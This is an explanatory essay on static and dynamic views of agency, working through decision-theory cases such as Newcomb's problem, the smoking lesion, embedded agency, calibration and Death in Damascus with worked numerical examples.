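# Static and dynamic views of agency: one-shot choosers and learners over time

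## What do the static and the dynamic views of agency say?

A theory of agency explains what it is to pursue a goal, and what separates doing so well from doing so badly. Much of the work on such theories in philosophy, economics and computer science starts from a decision problem, which loosely means any situation that calls for a choice, with the options, the possible outcomes and the agent's beliefs already specified. On the static view of agency, a theory should identify the best option in such a problem. On the dynamic view, a theory should describe how an agent comes to be in its situation, and how its beliefs and choices improve over time.

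### One choice, described twice

Suppose a woman who fishes from a small boat wakes to a red sky and has to decide whether to go out. A day at sea is worth 100 to her if the weather holds and −400 if a storm comes, because she would lose gear. A day ashore mending nets is worth 10 in any weather. She estimates the chance of a storm on such a morning at 0.2.

| | Storm (0.2) | No storm (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
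| Go out | −400 | 100 |
| Stay ashore | 10 | 10 |

The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and each cell holds an outcome with its utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Tables like this have been the standard form of a decision problem since Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes. The usual way to read an answer off the table is to choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

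EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

That is, we multiply the probability of each state *s* by the utility of doing *a* in that state, then add the results. Going out has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−400) + 0.8 × 100 = 0, and staying ashore has an expected utility of 10, so she should stay ashore. On the static view, the theory only has to identify that choice.

The dynamic view treats the same morning as one day in her working life. The 0.2 comes from about fifty red mornings she remembers, ten of which brought storms. She learned the −400 in a single afternoon in her second season, when she lost her nets; before that she would have guessed −50. Fishing the sheltered water behind the headland might deserve its own row, but it has never occurred to her. She also learned to weigh her options, since in her first year she went out whenever the other boats did.

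The right choice depends on what she has seen so far. With these utilities, going out is better when the probability of a storm is below 0.18, so if she had seen eight storms in fifty mornings, she would now be right to go. Her choices also affect what she can learn. On days she stays ashore, she sees whether the storm comes but never learns what she would have caught. On the dynamic view, this process of learning and choosing is the main subject, and the table describes one moment in it.

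Decision theorists recognize that someone has to draw up the decision table, whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the possibilities relevant to the decision. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, discusses the columns. Rational deliberation requires a person to identify every relevant possibility, and Kim argues that the beliefs and preferences that count as rational may change from one context of deliberation to another. Mullen (2018) discusses the rows, asking what counts as an option if an agent ought to choose the one that comes out best in light of its beliefs and desires. Mullen answers that in a typical case your options are the decisions you are certain you can make. A dynamic account must also describe how the rows and columns change as the agent learns. For the woman with the boat, this would include the day she first thinks of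 the headland.

### Newcomb's problem and three rules for choosing

The fishing table is convenient because her decision neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, lacks this convenience.

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

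Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two so that they differ in a single term. Let *s* be the hidden state (here, what is in the opaque box), *a* the act, and *e* what the agent receives:

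EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The "do" marks an intervention, an act treated as if someone had set it from outside, so that it provides no evidence about its causes. An agent following EDT updates its belief about the hidden state based on its act, whereas an agent following CDT does not.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way the agent chooses, and count utility in dollars. For the EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so it takes one. The CDT agent reasons that its act cannot now affect the probability that the million is there, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether it is there or not, so it takes both. The two theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box as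 soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with the example of employers, who try to predict whether employees will prove trustworthy and do somewhat better than chance. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one, so the case is not a settled refutation of either theory.

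An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, follows the policy that looks best according to its prior. A policy assigns an action to every history the agent might have, and a prior is the probabilities the agent starts with before it has evidence. In the problem above, a UDT agent takes one box, as the EDT agent does. The two agents choose differently if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only for agents who would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An EDT agent that sees both boxes full takes both, since its choice is no longer evidence about anything it cannot see. A UDT agent still leaves the small box. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Abram Demski describes UDT as widening the agent's options from single actions to whole policies.

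The three rules differ in which probabilities go into the formula and in what kind of thing the agent chooses. All three start from a problem that is already specified, including its numbers.

### Agents inside the world

That presupposition is harder to grant for some agents. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, survey the difficulties that arise for what they call embedded agents. They introduce the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

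Agents like Emmy have no clear input and output channels, and they are smaller than their environment. They can reason about and change themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these properties as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's own output ends.

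To Alexei, the game is a function that takes button presses as input and returns pixels. Choosing well means finding the input with the best output, an operation mathematicians write as arg max. Emmy has no such function because she is part of her environment, and which act she takes is one more fact about it. She will take only one act, so it is unclear what the other rows of her table describe.

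Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough, it may know that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so when it uses the usual method, conditional probability, to work out what would follow from taking the five, it gets 0/0. In a comment under *Decision Theory* (2018), a web version of that part of the survey, Demski pointed out that this can be harmless. The agent may imagine, absurdly, that it would have to be blind to take the five, but it loses nothing because it takes the ten. However, an agent can also get stuck taking the five and holding absurd beliefs about the ten.

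Demski and Garrabrant construct an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail.

The argument is about the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If there were a proof of this sentence, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth, and this can itself be proved. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if it is provable that a proof of P would imply P,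 then P is provable. So a proof of the sentence exists, and the agent takes the five.

A defender of the static view can answer most cases of a bad table by saying that the agent needs a theory of knowledge to get its beliefs right before it applies the rule. That reply seems fair for the woman with the boat. It works less well here, because the sentence the agent relies on is true and the agent follows its rule exactly. But the example doesn't support learning as a remedy either, since Demski and Garrabrant describe the error as stable, one that the agent cannot escape by learning or by thinking about the problem for longer.

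Emmy's small size causes another problem. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Emmy cannot store even one world in full detail, so the true one is not on her list, and several theoretical guarantees for Bayesian learning fail. Her columns can only be rough summaries. John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* compares this to a street map of New York, which has no room for every atom of the streets and is useful because it leaves most of them out. The map is also part of the city, so using it can change what it describes. If a navigation service recommends a quiet road to enough drivers, the road stops being quiet. An embedded agent has to make its own table with limited means, and the world may change in response to that table.

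### Demski and Wentworth in 2019

Demski used the terms "static" and "dynamic" for the contrast in 2019, in a discussion with Wentworth beneath that post. He credited the picture to conversations with the pseudonymous writer komponisto, and said that much of the detail came from discussions with Steve Rayhawk.

Wentworth described the simplest embedded agent as a finite piece of a vast circuit that takes in information, does some calculation and outputs one decision. Demski answered that one should picture an agent more as a flow through a fluid. Wentworth then defined a one-shot agent as a system that takes in data, processes it and outputs actions directed at a goal. He defined a dynamic agent as a system that repeatedly takes in data and outputs decisions, gradually improving by some measure of performance.

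Demski's distinction is slightly different, because Wentworth was sorting systems and Demski was mostly sorting ways of theorising about them. In Demski's sense, thinking statically means giving an agent a decision problem and asking what it should do. Thinking dynamically means describing how the agent updates, without promising that its action in any particular circumstance is optimal. The two distinctions often coincide, but one can also think dynamically about a one-shot agent, by asking where it came from, or statically about a learner, by analysing the choice it faces at a given moment. Demski said that a learning picture still allows static snapshots.

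He objected that static theorists do not ask how the agent came to be in its situation. He rejected the smoking lesion, a standard case in which one gene causes both smoking and cancer, for the same reason. He also objected that they leave the agent's uncertainty to a separate theory of belief, and so overlook that an agent must learn how to act. His last complaint was that they expect single choices to be correct, when a limited agent can at best move in the right direction over time.

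The last complaint rests on logical non-omniscience, which means not knowing all the consequences of what one believes, for lack of computation. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out the best opening move, but nobody has worked it out. Demski extended the point from belief to action. An agent may understand its situation well and still not have learned to respond to it, as when the woman with the boat knows her 0.2 and her −400 but follows the other boats out anyway. This is the hardest of his complaints to accept, because accepting it means giving up verdicts on particular choices, which people usually want from a theory of decision. Wentworth accepted that a theory of dynamic agency is necessary and objected mainly to starting with it.

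### A long plan can still be static

A theory can cover many choices and still be static. Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to an embedded agent that acts, observes and acts again over a fixed lifetime. They find one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT, one in which the agent treats only its next action as evidence and one in which it treats its entire policy as evidence. But they assume that the agent starts with a model of its environment, and that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent. They say they are interested in problems of planning rather than problems of poor modelling, and their theory doesn't explain how the agent acquires the model.

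The length of a plan, which computer scientists call its horizon, is a separate matter. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a tutoring program. A program that follows a fixed sequence of teaching, testing and re-teaching has a finite horizon, while one that teaches until the student has mastered a concept has an indefinite horizon. In either case, the designer might give the program a complete model of the student or let it build one from experience.

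AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is harder to classify as static or dynamic. It repeatedly acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its prior covers every computable environment and gives an environment generated by a program of length ℓ a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments start out more likely. AIXI learns, because its observations rule out programs, and it explores when the information is worth the reward it gives up. But a single formula, which no computer could evaluate, fixes in advance what AIXI will do after every possible history. Demski and Garrabrant group AIXI with Alexei, as an agent outside the world it acts on.

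One can also describe Bayesian learning as a process in which better hypotheses gain weight at the expense of worse ones, so I think it is too quick to call every Bayesian agent static. The usual treatment of AIXI is static because it takes the prior and unlimited computation as given and uses the best action at every step as its standard. UDT is similar. Its policy may cover an agent's whole life, but the agent still selects it once, using a prior that the theory does not explain.

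Demski later distinguishes a "decision-point" from a "decision problem" in *coherent care*. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment and the actions open to it. A decision problem is a rule that specifies what world results when a given decision procedure is placed in it; in a revised copy of *coherent care*, the rule also returns a utility. One decision problem can apply the procedure at many decision-points and still be what he calls a classical problem, one with no learning, in which the agent has to understand its situation from the start. In a learning-theoretic problem, the theorist also has to work out whether and when the agent can come to understand its situation.

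A dynamic theory must also assume an initial state, a rule for how the agent changes, and a measure of improvement. Learning does not guarantee good beliefs either. Demski notes that Bayesian updating may never bring an agent's probabilities into line with the facts. The two views differ in what they take as given and what they explain.

| | Takes as given | Explains |
|---|---|---|
| Static view | The options, the possible states, the utilities, and the agent's current probabilities or its prior | Which action or policy is best |
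| Dynamic view | A starting state, a rule for learning, a source of experience, and a measure of improvement | How the agent came to its present beliefs, options and habits of choice, and whether they get better |

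## Does it matter how the agent came to face its choice?

Demski complained that static theorists never ask how an agent came to be in its situation, and he used the smoking lesion as his example. In this imaginary case, a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk of cancer, and the same is true among people without it. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

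### The lesion with numbers

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that all of them get cancer and nobody else does. Of the people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a town of 1,000, that makes 160 smokers with the lesion and 160 without, so half of all smokers have it. Of the 680 non-smokers, 40 have it, or about 6%. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and cancer −100.

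| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 |
| Abstain | −0.06 × 100 = −6 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |

An agent following EDT abstains, because smoking would be bad news about its genes. An agent following CDT smokes, because it already either has the lesion or lacks it, and smoking adds 10 either way. Most people side with CDT, and the case usually serves as an argument against EDT.

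If the town's 1,000 residents are all CDT agents who like smoking, they all smoke. Since 200 of them have the lesion, a smoker's chance of having it is 20%, the same as any resident's. The correlation that the problem relied on disappears because the lesion no longer affects who smokes. The correlation is also absent if the residents are all EDT agents who believe the original figures, because then nobody smokes and the 50% figure for smokers applies to no one.

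If the CDT agent were a rarity in a town of ordinary people, the figures would be true of her neighbours but not of her. She would smoke with or without the lesion, so her own chance of having it is still 20%. In *tobytrem's shortform*, a commenter replying to tobytrem called such an agent a CDT mutant and said she would be mistaken to apply the population's statistics to herself. The commenter saw only two other ways to run the test, lying to the agent about the statistics or mangling the agent by building a lesion into it.

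Demski's argument is close to this one. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To test a decision theory on a case, we imagine an agent that follows the theory in that case.
2. The agent's beliefs should fit the world that results when agents like it follow the theory.
3. When CDT agents who like smoking face the lesion case, smokers have the lesion no more often than anyone else.
4. The case as told requires the agent to believe that smokers like itself have the lesion more often.
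5. So nobody can put a CDT agent with fitting beliefs into the case, and what CDT recommends there cannot count against it.

An EDT agent doesn't fit the lesion story either, so similar reasoning removes the support the case seemed to give CDT over EDT. This is the more important result, since few people wanted to use the case against CDT in the first place.

The step most open to dispute is the demand that the agent's beliefs fit the resulting world. Demski thinks it is deeply unfair to describe a problem to an agent incorrectly and still expect the right answer. But he says his argument only requires readers to agree that cases where the beliefs fit are meaningfully different from cases where they don't.

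### The tickle defence and Lewis's reply

One can keep the lesion case by having the lesion affect whether people enjoy tobacco. Suppose 80% of people with the lesion enjoy it, 20% of people without the lesion do, and everyone who enjoys it smokes. A town of CDT agents then matches the original figures exactly, with 320 smokers, half of whom have the lesion.

But each of these people knows whether she enjoys tobacco. A woman who does has a 50% chance of having the lesion, whether she smokes or abstains. The EDT formula gives smoking a value of 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining a value of −50. So she smokes, as she would under CDT.

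This is the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that a "tickle" is a reliable sign of the hidden state. Once the agent has noticed it, her act carries no further information about that state. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has such a sign in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. He assumed that if a hidden cause leads a rational person to smoke, it does so by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. If she accepts this and knows what she believes and wants, she assigns the lesion the same probability whether she smokes or not, so the evidential and causal calculations agree. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's claim that EDT gives correct prescriptions to a decision maker who appropriately monitors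 her own deliberation.

The defence also applies to Newcomb's problem, because whatever allowed the predictor to foresee the choice should show up in the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent has taken these into account, its act gives it no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. It therefore takes both boxes, a result that some supporters of EDT do not want.

Huttegger also finds that Eells's basic argument leaves unclear where the beliefs and desires in the metatickle come from, and whether the agent has them at the start or forms them by deliberating. Huttegger connects this gap with a general feature of rational choice theory, which treats drawing up a decision problem as a step that comes before applying the theory.

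David Lewis replied to the tickle defence in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He granted that the defence shows a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, at least if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he denied that decision theory should apply only to fully rational agents. We can still ask what would be rational for a partly rational person, and whether her methods of choosing will lead her to choose correctly. It seems reasonable to want a theory to cover such people, since people are often poor judges of their own motives.

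Demski responds that an agent that can't introspect on its desires can still learn about them by watching what it does. Suppose a woman can't tell whether she has a taste for tobacco. People with the lesion accept 80% of the cigarettes they are offered, and people without it accept 20%. At the first offer, accepting would put her chance of having the lesion at 50%, and refusing would put it at 6%. That difference of 44 percentage points lowers her expected utility by more than the 10 units she would gain by accepting, so under EDT she refuses.

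Now suppose she has responded to ten offers by habit and accepted eight. Her chance of having the lesion is already about 99.9%. Even if she treats the eleventh choice as evidence of the same kind, accepting would raise the figure to 99.98% and refusing would lower it to 99.6%. That difference is worth less than half a unit, so she accepts. Like the tickle, her track record leaves her choice with little to add as evidence about the lesion, but she has no such record when she decides whether to smoke her first cigarette.

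Demski also tried to build a lesion case for agents that lack self-knowledge by design. He imagines two kinds of robot, made in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values its own destruction at −100. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate what to do, but the part of it that forms beliefs cannot read them. So a robot can learn which kind it is only from its own actions.

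If the robots follow EDT and occasionally act at random, the smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than they would by accident. With an accident rate of 1%, smoking and abstaining are equally good for them when they smoke about 1.5% of the time. They give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT smoke. In this lesion case, the robots' beliefs fit their world, and EDT does worse than CDT. However, Demski calls this a bad agent design, and he later remarked that one could refuse to build such agents.

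Agents who lack self-knowledge are a problem for CDT too. Demski describes an absent-minded football fan who can never remember which team is his favourite but who, when he buys a team's gear on impulse, almost always buys the right team's. Suppose a shop sells mugs for five teams, and his impulses are right 95% of the time. His own team's mug is worth 10 to him and any other −10. Under CDT he gives each mug a one-in-five chance of being the right one, values it at −6, and buys nothing. Under EDT he values buying a mug on impulse at 9, so he buys one. Lewis was right that partly rational people need advice too, but cases like this make it doubtful that the advice should always be based on CDT.

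### Advice, design and observation

Lewis and Demski disagree partly because they want different things from a decision theory. In *coherent care*, Demski distinguishes three stances a theorist can take. On the advice stance, decision theory is the general study of good advice for someone facing a choice. On the design stance, the theorist builds decision procedures and asks which do well across many problems. On the naturalist stance, agency is a phenomenon in the world, and a theory is good to the extent that it helps us understand agency.

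An adviser looking at the lesion case sees only what Demski calls a decision-point and many theorists would call the decision problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, for example, treats a set of options as a decision problem, and the theory recommends an option in the set with the highest utility. Nothing is wrong with the smoker's decision-point, since her probabilities add up and her preferences are consistent. If the case has a flaw, an adviser who looks only at the decision-point can't find it.

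A designer also has to ask how the agent came to face its choice, so Demski defines a decision problem as a rule for what world results from a given procedure. The rule may involve chance, and it may depend on the procedure's answers but not on its source code.

Under this definition, if we put CDT into the lesion problem, we get a world in which 20% of smokers have the lesion, while the figure in the decision-point we gave the procedure was 50%. Lewis's partly rational agent also looks different from this stance, because designers don't normally introduce flaws on purpose.

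### When do an agent's beliefs fit its world?

Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure if the beliefs supplied to the procedure match the world that the procedure helps produce. He gives two definitions with different consequences.

For observation calibration, every call to the procedure comes with an observation *o*, and the agent remembers nothing else. Let *P* be the probabilities of the worlds that result when this procedure is placed in this problem. The agent's degree of belief *b* in any proposition *X* must then satisfy

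b(X) = P(X | o), whenever P(o) > 0.

The agent's utility estimates must match in the same way. If the observation never occurs, the definition does not constrain what the agent believes when asked about it.

The lesion problem fails this test for CDT, as we have seen. EDT is harder to assess because an agent with calibrated beliefs gives probability zero to any act it is certain not to take, and EDT then has to divide zero by zero, as in the case of the five- and ten-dollar bills. As one remedy, Demski considers letting the agent take every act by accident with some tiny probability. If accidents are equally common among people with and without the lesion, then 20% of the few smokers have the lesion even in a town where everyone means to abstain. EDT now gives −10 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, the same values as CDT, so under this kind of calibration both theories recommend smoking.

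Another remedy would be to make an EDT agent avoid any act that it gives probability zero. Demski considers this a defect, because whoever writes the problem could then force the agent into any act by giving the alternatives probability zero. He points to a similar danger in learning, where an agent that starts out wrongly convinced that some act is catastrophic will avoid it, gather little evidence about it, and remain convinced.

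Demski offers calibration as a stand-in for a full account of learning. He doesn't think it is realistic, since agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances. Until someone has a full account for a given case, he thinks we should at least require beliefs that learning could have led to. This requirement is static in form, since it concerns only whether beliefs match a world, but the reason for it comes from the dynamic view.

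### Transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb, the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, seems at first to fail for the same reason as the lesion case. The predictor fills the large box only for agents who would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. In the usual story, the agent sees the large box full and has to choose. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes never sees this. A CDT agent would take both, so it can't end up in front of a full large box, just as it can't end up in the lesion case.

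Demski noticed the resemblance but still felt that transparent Newcomb was well defined. Observation calibration supports him. We can place any procedure in the problem and run it:

| Answer to "what would you do on seeing the large box full?" | What the predictor does | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Fills the large box | Both boxes full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Leaves the large box empty | Only the small box full | $1,000 |

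An agent that would leave the small box observes "the large box is full", and the observation is true. If the agent would take both boxes, this observation never occurs outside the predictor's reasoning, so the definition places no constraint on it. Both kinds of agent fit the problem, and we can compare their payoffs.

Transparent Newcomb has a rule that covers every answer a procedure might give, so if we delete the sentence in which the agent sees a full box, the rule still determines what each agent will see. The lesion story gives a statistic about people's choices but no mechanism by which those choices would produce it. If we delete the statistic, all that remains is a town in which everyone has a 20% chance of cancer and smoking is pleasant. If we add a mechanism, such as an inherited taste for tobacco, we have to say what the agent knows about it, and the answer may remove the conflict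 between the theories.

The verdict in favour of transparent Newcomb depends on exempting observations that never occur, and Demski's other definition removes that exemption. Under subjective-state calibration, the observation is the agent's entire state of mind, and its beliefs must be accurate across all occasions when that state arises, including those when a predictor is only imagining the agent. When the predictor asks what a two-boxing procedure would do in front of a full box, the procedure receives the belief "the large box is full". That belief is false because the predictor is about to leave the box empty, so the problem isn't calibrated for two-boxers.

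The predictor can restore calibration by imagining an agent that believes only that the box *appears* full and that it may itself be part of a prediction. Suppose this is a CDT agent that cares how much money its real counterpart ends up with. Leaving the small box costs $1,000 if the agent is real, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the other box if the agent is imaginary. So it should leave the small box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is imaginary.

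Demski concludes that observation calibration favours UDT, while subjective-state calibration favours theories in which an agent acts on everything it has observed. He leans towards observation calibration because it seems to allow a wider range of problems, including those with powerful predictors, but he says he could come to see the two as equally expressive. Requiring an agent's beliefs to fit its world therefore doesn't by itself settle what a decision theory should recommend.

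### The theorist's problem and the agent's problem

Demski discussed a related question with Chris Leong, who also writes about decision theory. Leong started from a complete description of a world, which already implies what the agent in it will do. Only one action is consistent with that description, so on the most straightforward reading, asking what the agent should do is trivial. Leong proposed restoring a real choice by erasing some of the information until several actions are consistent with what remains.

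Demski objected that this makes erasing information a tool for the theorist, when the agent also has to reason about actions it won't take. In his picture, the theorist receives a world with a gap where the agent should be and has to choose what to put there. In the case of the five- and ten-dollar bills, the world contains the money and this gap. Once the theorist fills the gap, the agent faces a complete world and may know its own source code. The theorist has to find an agent that will then reason its way to the ten. Some designs get stuck on the five and others never meet the difficulty, so the theorist can face a problem that the agent doesn't.

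Demski illustrated the point with a dinner. A predictor cooks you a meal, choosing only among dishes that it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you can infer that you are going to eat it. Demski's advice is to be someone who would refuse. The predictor will then never serve you that dish, so you will never have to refuse it. On this view, it counts in a procedure's favour that an agent using it can't end up in a bad situation. For the same reason, he counts it in favour of EDT agents that they fit the lesion case poorly.

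Leong wanted a way to judge from outside whether an actual agent had chosen well, and he thought Demski's approach took for granted the step from the real world to a theoretical problem with its options already marked. Demski replied that the theorist is part of the world too, so a firm outside view may rest on assumptions that have to be dropped later. In the end they more or less agreed that they wanted to investigate different things first.

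### Advice for situations that good agents avoid

People often want advice for situations that a well-designed agent would never enter. A coastguard's instructions for a capsized boat are useful even if no prudent sailor would have gone out that day. Telling someone in the water that a better decision procedure would have kept them ashore doesn't help them. Likewise, someone facing a full large box can point out that the money is there, that nothing they do will remove it, and that the small box holds another $1,000.

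With a perfect predictor, Demski can answer that this person doesn't exist, since anyone who would act on the argument never sees the full box. That answer fails if the predictor sometimes errs. If it is right 99 times in 100, one two-boxer in a hundred finds the large box full and leaves with $1,001,000. Such people exist and their beliefs are accurate, so the problem is observation-calibrated for them. On average, two-boxers still do far worse than agents that leave the small box whenever the large one is full, by the same margin as in the original problem. A designer choosing one procedure for all these cases should prefer the one that leaves the small box, but an adviser who meets one of the lucky two-boxers can still truthfully say that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

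Some philosophers therefore accept both verdicts. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in William MacAskill, who allows that an act can be right even though the right sort of person to be would act otherwise. Demski rejects this view. He thinks we should judge procedures by their average performance in calibrated problems. Leaving the small box is better by that standard, though a UDT agent needs a prior that the problem does not supply. He also argues that an agent is a set of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one another.

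The appeal to average performance will persuade a designer, but it has less force for the person at the boxes, who faces the choice only once and can see that the predictor was wrong about them this time. In the lesion case, asking how the agents came to face their choice shows that their own choices would not produce the statistic. In transparent Newcomb with a fallible predictor, everyone can agree on how the agent came to see a full box and still disagree about what it should do.

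## Does it matter by what path an agent reaches a stable choice?

An agent can change what it has reason to do by deliberating. If a predictor has foreseen its choice, then whenever the agent starts to lean towards an option, it learns something about what the predictor has done, and another option may look better. Static treatments of such problems look for an equilibrium, a state in which no participant has reason to change its choice, or in which further deliberation gives an agent no reason to change its leaning. But a problem may have several equilibria, or one that no realistic process reaches. We can't tell from a list of equilibria which of them an agent will reach, from which starting points, or whether it will reach any.

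### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death follows an appointment book that he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city named in the book.

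Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man and the trip to Aleppo costs him 1. Let *p* be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. He trusts the predictions completely, so *p* is also his probability that the book says Aleppo. Under CDT, his options are worth

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

U(Damascus) = 10p

If he is sure he will stay, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 0, so he should go. If he is sure he will go, Damascus is worth 10 and Aleppo −1, so he should stay. The options are equally good only at *p* = 0.45, where each is worth 4.5.

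Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines a ratifiable act as one that has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. He proves that if an agent knows it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, it must be certain from the start that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so such an agent is already certain that it will take both. In a case with the form of Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable, so no initial probabilities can satisfy all of these assumptions. Such a case has no equilibrium if we count only definite choices as equilibria.

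### A rule for making up one's mind

Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deliberation as a process. The agent starts in a state of indecision, which Skyrms calls the status quo, with a probability for each act it might perform. The expected utility of the status quo is the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The agent then raises the probability of the acts that look better than the status quo, recalculates the utilities, and repeats.

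Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out one of Skyrms's rules. An act's gain is the amount by which its utility exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not. The new probability of act *a* is

new p(a) = (k · p(a) + gain(a)) / (k + sum of all gains)

The number *k* is an "index of caution", and an agent with a higher *k* changes its mind more slowly.

Suppose the man starts at *p* = 0.2 with *k* = 10. Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 2, so the status quo is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3. Aleppo's gain is 4 and Damascus's is zero, so the new *p* is (10 × 0.2 + 4) / (10 + 4), or about 0.43. The table shows his next two steps, and also covers a man who starts nearly sure that he will go and a man with very little caution.

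| Step | Start 0.2, k = 10 | Start 0.9, k = 10 | Start 0.2, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The two cautious men approach 0.45 from opposite sides, while the incautious one keeps swinging between the cities, though all three have the same equilibrium. Skyrms says that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when the act beats the status quo, and raises the total probability of the acts that do. Pacuit notes that all such rules have the same fixed points. An agent may still fail to reach one. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that in Death in Damascus a good-seeking rule is sure to converge if it runs continuously, but may oscillate if it moves in steps. An agent can avoid oscillating by making its adjustments smaller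 over time.

This model requires the agent to have probabilities for its own acts, and some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have them. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) looks for a middle course. It considers an agent that sees itself as part of nature and reasons about itself as it reasons about anything else. Such an agent takes itself to control a set of options when its probabilities for them track how desirable it finds them. This seems more natural for an embedded agent than a model of the world that leaves out its own future acts.

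### Having to act

The man must be in one city or the other tomorrow, and indecision doesn't determine which. Philosophers have replied to this objection in several ways.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. As Armendt reports, Arntzenius concludes that a rational person is always at the equilibrium, and that acting from it amounts to performing a mixed act, in this case going to Aleppo with probability 0.45. James Joyce instead requires the agent to use all freely available relevant information. The man keeps gaining such information by deliberating until he reaches equilibrium, where the options are tied and he may pick either.

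Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition, because it gives correct advice at every moment of deliberation. If the man has to leave when his *p* is 0.2, he should go to Aleppo, which is worth 7 to him at that moment.

Armendt uses the same idea to answer a well-known counterexample to CDT by Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Because Mary doubts that she will shoot, she doubts that she has the lesion, and CDT recommends shooting. But most people who shoot have the lesion and miss, so Egan concludes that CDT recommends an act she should expect to turn out badly. Armendt replies that once Mary expects to miss, CDT recommends refraining. If she then expects to refrain, she has reason to think she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Egan's intuition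 that she should refrain comes from stopping after one step, with no reason to stop there.

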